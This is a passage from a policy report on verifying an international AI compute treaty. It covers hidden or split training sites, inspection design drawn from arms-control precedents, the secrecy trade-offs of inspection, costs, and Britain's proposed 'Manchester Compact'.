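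It also warns that nobody could fully rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. As dangerous training comes to require fewer chips, finding hidden sites will probably become unworkable before monitoring declared sites or tracking new chips does.

### Splitting work across small sites

A company could also avoid inspections by dividing its chips among several sites. Under the illustrative tiers, a site with 900 H100s is too small for international inspectors. Twelve such sites together have 10,800 chips, enough for a training run of 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. That is more than three times the European Union's threshold. New training methods make this more practical because they greatly reduce the amount of data the sites need to exchange.

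Adding up all the chips under one owner is the obvious remedy, but the owner could evade the count by using front companies, as Aum Shinrikyo did to buy chemicals, or by renting from several cloud providers that each see only part of the work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls this "compute structuring", after the practice of splitting bank deposits to avoid money-laundering reports. Cloud providers would have trouble detecting it unless they shared customer information.

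Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, which would make it harder to train a large model on them. Internet providers could also look for the data transfers that distributed training requires, though a skilled operator might disguise these transfers. Mueller, the strongest sceptic discussed in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, thinks that controlling AI computing would require total control of distributed computing, which is unrealistic. That objection is too strong for now, since relatively few large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power. But large training runs could become much harder to detect within a decade, according to the same review.

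Inspections are even less suited to controlling finished models, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. *Beyond Training* (2026) points to networks such as Petals and Bittensor, which can split a single request among computers in different places. Many small installations could together do as much work as a major data centre, with each too small to attract attention.

Governments may be best able to hide AI facilities and chips. Barnett expects some to refuse inspections of military data centres, or to stockpile chips before a treaty takes effect. The Convention provides for challenge inspections in such cases, but no party has requested one. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had a similar problem in Iran, where an opposition group exposed a secret nuclear programme in 2002. IAEA inspectors then confirmed that Iran had broken its obligations.

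### The Uppsala study of 99 compliance mechanisms

Arms control treaties offer some evidence on who should inspect and how. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, a 2026 project by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari at Uppsala University in Sweden, compared 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015.

In two-party treaties, the states inspected each other under 95 per cent of the mechanisms. Under a 1987 treaty, for example, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory. In treaties with more parties, an international organisation provided the inspectors in 47.4 per cent of cases, compared with 4.9 per cent in two-party treaties. Andersson Sundén and colleagues explain that hundreds of mutual inspections would be hard to coordinate, and that an accused state would find it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as political.

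International organisations were also eight to nine times as likely as individual states to use remote monitoring. The IAEA has cameras and seals at nuclear sites, and the nuclear test ban organisation uses a network of 337 facilities to detect explosions. These figures describe what governments chose, not what worked best, and several mechanisms often come from the same treaty. They still suggest that an AI treaty with many parties would need its own inspectors, while an agreement between only the United States and China might not.

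The study proposes a new organisation with three kinds of power:

- It would continuously collect data on electricity, chip exports and the use of cloud services, along with readings that companies volunteered.
- Its inspectors would visit the largest sites routinely, and other sites after an unusual reading or a request from a party.
- Some anomalies would trigger a challenge inspection automatically, so no government would have to make an accusation.

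Continuous monitoring makes more sense for AI than random visits because a training run can be over in three months. If inspectors made 137 random visits a year across 1,325 sites, they would have only about a 2.5 per cent chance of arriving at a given site during a particular 90-day run. Records might reveal the run later, but by then the company could have copied the model.

Automatic alarms would produce many false positives. If 1,000 sites each had a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm every month, the organisation would have to investigate about 120 a year, more than half the number of industry inspections the OPCW carried out in 2024. But false alarms would also make inspections less embarrassing. A government would more readily accept a visit that was usually caused by a faulty sensor than one prompted by a rival's accusation of cheating. It could still refuse entry, and the parties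 would have to agree in advance on what counted as an anomaly.

### Why secrets make inspection difficult

Remote monitoring doesn't solve the problem that inspectors can also be spies. Vaynman and Volpe argue in *Dual Use Deception* that this problem depends on two features of a technology.

A treaty needs more intrusive inspections when outsiders can't easily distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. Anyone can tell a battleship from a cargo ship, so countries could limit battleships without inspecting shipyards. Inspectors are also more likely to see secrets unrelated to the treaty when armed forces and businesses use the technology widely.

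Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of both problems a "dead zone", where a light inspection could miss cheating and a thorough one would reveal too much. Their example is anti-satellite weapons, since a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. In the 1970s and 1980s, American and Soviet negotiators failed three times to agree on a ban. The Reagan administration told Congress that the necessary inspections could reveal too much about American satellites.

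| | Chemicals | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Distinguishing permitted from forbidden work | Hard, because the same reactor can make a pesticide or a nerve agent, but samples can reveal a banned chemical | Hard, because the same chips can train a medical model or a hacking model, but inspectors may be able to measure the size of the run |
| Military use | A few specialised units | Likely to spread through many weapons and support systems |
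| Civilian use | Throughout the economy | Increasingly throughout the economy |
| Secrets at risk | Recipes and industrial processes | Model weights, training methods and any military work on the same chips |

AI looks harder to inspect than chemicals, mainly because it has wider military use. Inspectors at a pesticide plant are unlikely to learn much about a country's air force, but a data centre might train models for intelligence agencies as well as ordinary customers. A leak could also do more harm, because someone who steals a pesticide recipe still needs a factory to make the pesticide, while stolen model weights are already a finished product.

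Vaynman and Volpe conclude that efforts to control AI will face "insurmountable challenges". That goes further than their evidence, because they studied 24 weapons technologies and deliberately left out technologies that only support weapons. They also give modern biotechnology the same rating as chemicals, with few military uses, many civilian ones, and difficulty telling the two apart. Yet the Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors and the Biological Weapons Convention doesn't. One reason is political. Belfield notes that the American drug industry lobbied against biological inspections in the 1990s to protect its trade secrets, while the chemical industry had helped design the inspections it would face.

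Different uses of a technology can also become easier to tell apart. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union launched missiles and space rockets from the same sites, and talks on a missile freeze failed. By the 1970s missiles were kept in silos, unlike space rockets, so satellites could distinguish them, and the superpowers agreed on limits. An AI treaty might create such a difference on purpose. Several draft treaties would restrict the speed of connections between chips. A site with slow connections could run models for customers but would be poorly suited to large training runs.

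Negotiators could also give inspectors less to check. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance but could still carry them out. Inspectors would need to know only whether a run had exceeded the limit, not what the model was for.

Even this would leak information, because records of chip use could reveal how often a company runs experiments, how reliable its chips are and how quickly its country could assemble computing power in a crisis. Daley wants systems that confirm compliance and let the inspected side see exactly what the systems collected and passed on. Researchers have reduced such leaks in six limited tests, but not yet in a whole system facing a hostile state.

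Daley warns that inspections can set off a cycle in which a government that fears spying restricts what inspectors can see, and its rival, now less certain, demands more access. In 1963, when instruments could not always tell a nuclear test from an earthquake, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that required inspections.

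Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating what states do with AI instead of what they build. Inspectors could then investigate harmful acts, as the OPCW investigates chemical attacks, without entering data centres. But they could investigate only after the damage was done, and the OPCW took more than nine years to report who had attacked Kafr Zeita.

### Cost, scarce inspectors and changing rules

There is a precedent for inspection on the scale that large data centres would need. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, and the upper estimate for the number of data centres above 10 MW is roughly the same as that number of facilities. But continuous monitoring costs more than occasional visits. *Governing dual-use technologies* suggests that expense may be one reason the New START nuclear treaty dropped the permanent inspectors that an earlier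 agreement had placed at missile factories.

Hiring inspectors may be harder than paying for their travel. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put inspectors' pay at the IAEA and OPCW at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, compared with $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers at leading AI companies. The OPCW also loses experienced people because it limits most staff to seven years.

Higher salaries would be affordable. A hundred inspectors at $1 million each would cost $100 million a year, roughly the OPCW's whole budget but less than 0.3 per cent of the cost of the New Carlisle data centre. Many inspectors wouldn't need such rare skills, because technicians can count chips and check seals. Software could also help with the paperwork, and a report from the OPCW (2026) proposes using AI to process chemical declarations. But Daley points out that software that is better at finding violations is also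 better at extracting secrets from the same data.

Rules for AI would also go out of date quickly. The Convention's inspection procedures have changed little since 1997, while Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect AI capabilities to change every 6 to 24 months. The IAEA took more than a decade after its founding to agree on its standard inspection terms. The Convention's simplified amendment procedure is a more encouraging precedent, since the parties used it to list the Novichok agents less than two years after the Salisbury attack. An AI treaty could let a technical body revise the thresholds in a similar way. Daley also recommends that governments and companies begin short rounds of joint testing before they negotiate. Faster revision would not solve the problem of having so many sites to inspect, though, and lowering the inspection threshold from 10,000 to 100 H100s could add tens of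 thousands more.

### Britain's proposal for disclosure and independent checks

The British government has proposed a less intrusive arrangement. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 30 November 2026) sets out Andy Burnham's plan for a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20. AI developers would tell governments and the public about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly. Independent experts could check that the developers were managing those risks.

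The proposal covers developers rather than data centres, and the announcement mentions neither chip declarations nor a right to enter sites. It would therefore protect secrets better than chemical-style inspections but be less likely to expose a project a government wanted to hide. Much depends on whether the experts could choose what to examine. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models, is due to publish more detail on the proposed standards before the next G20 meeting.

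Few recent agreements have gone further than voluntary disclosure. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues report that nearly 40 per cent of the 128 arms control treaties they examined in a separate Uppsala project had no oversight. Governments created 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Wan and colleagues think such agreements need some trust between rivals when both feel highly vulnerable.
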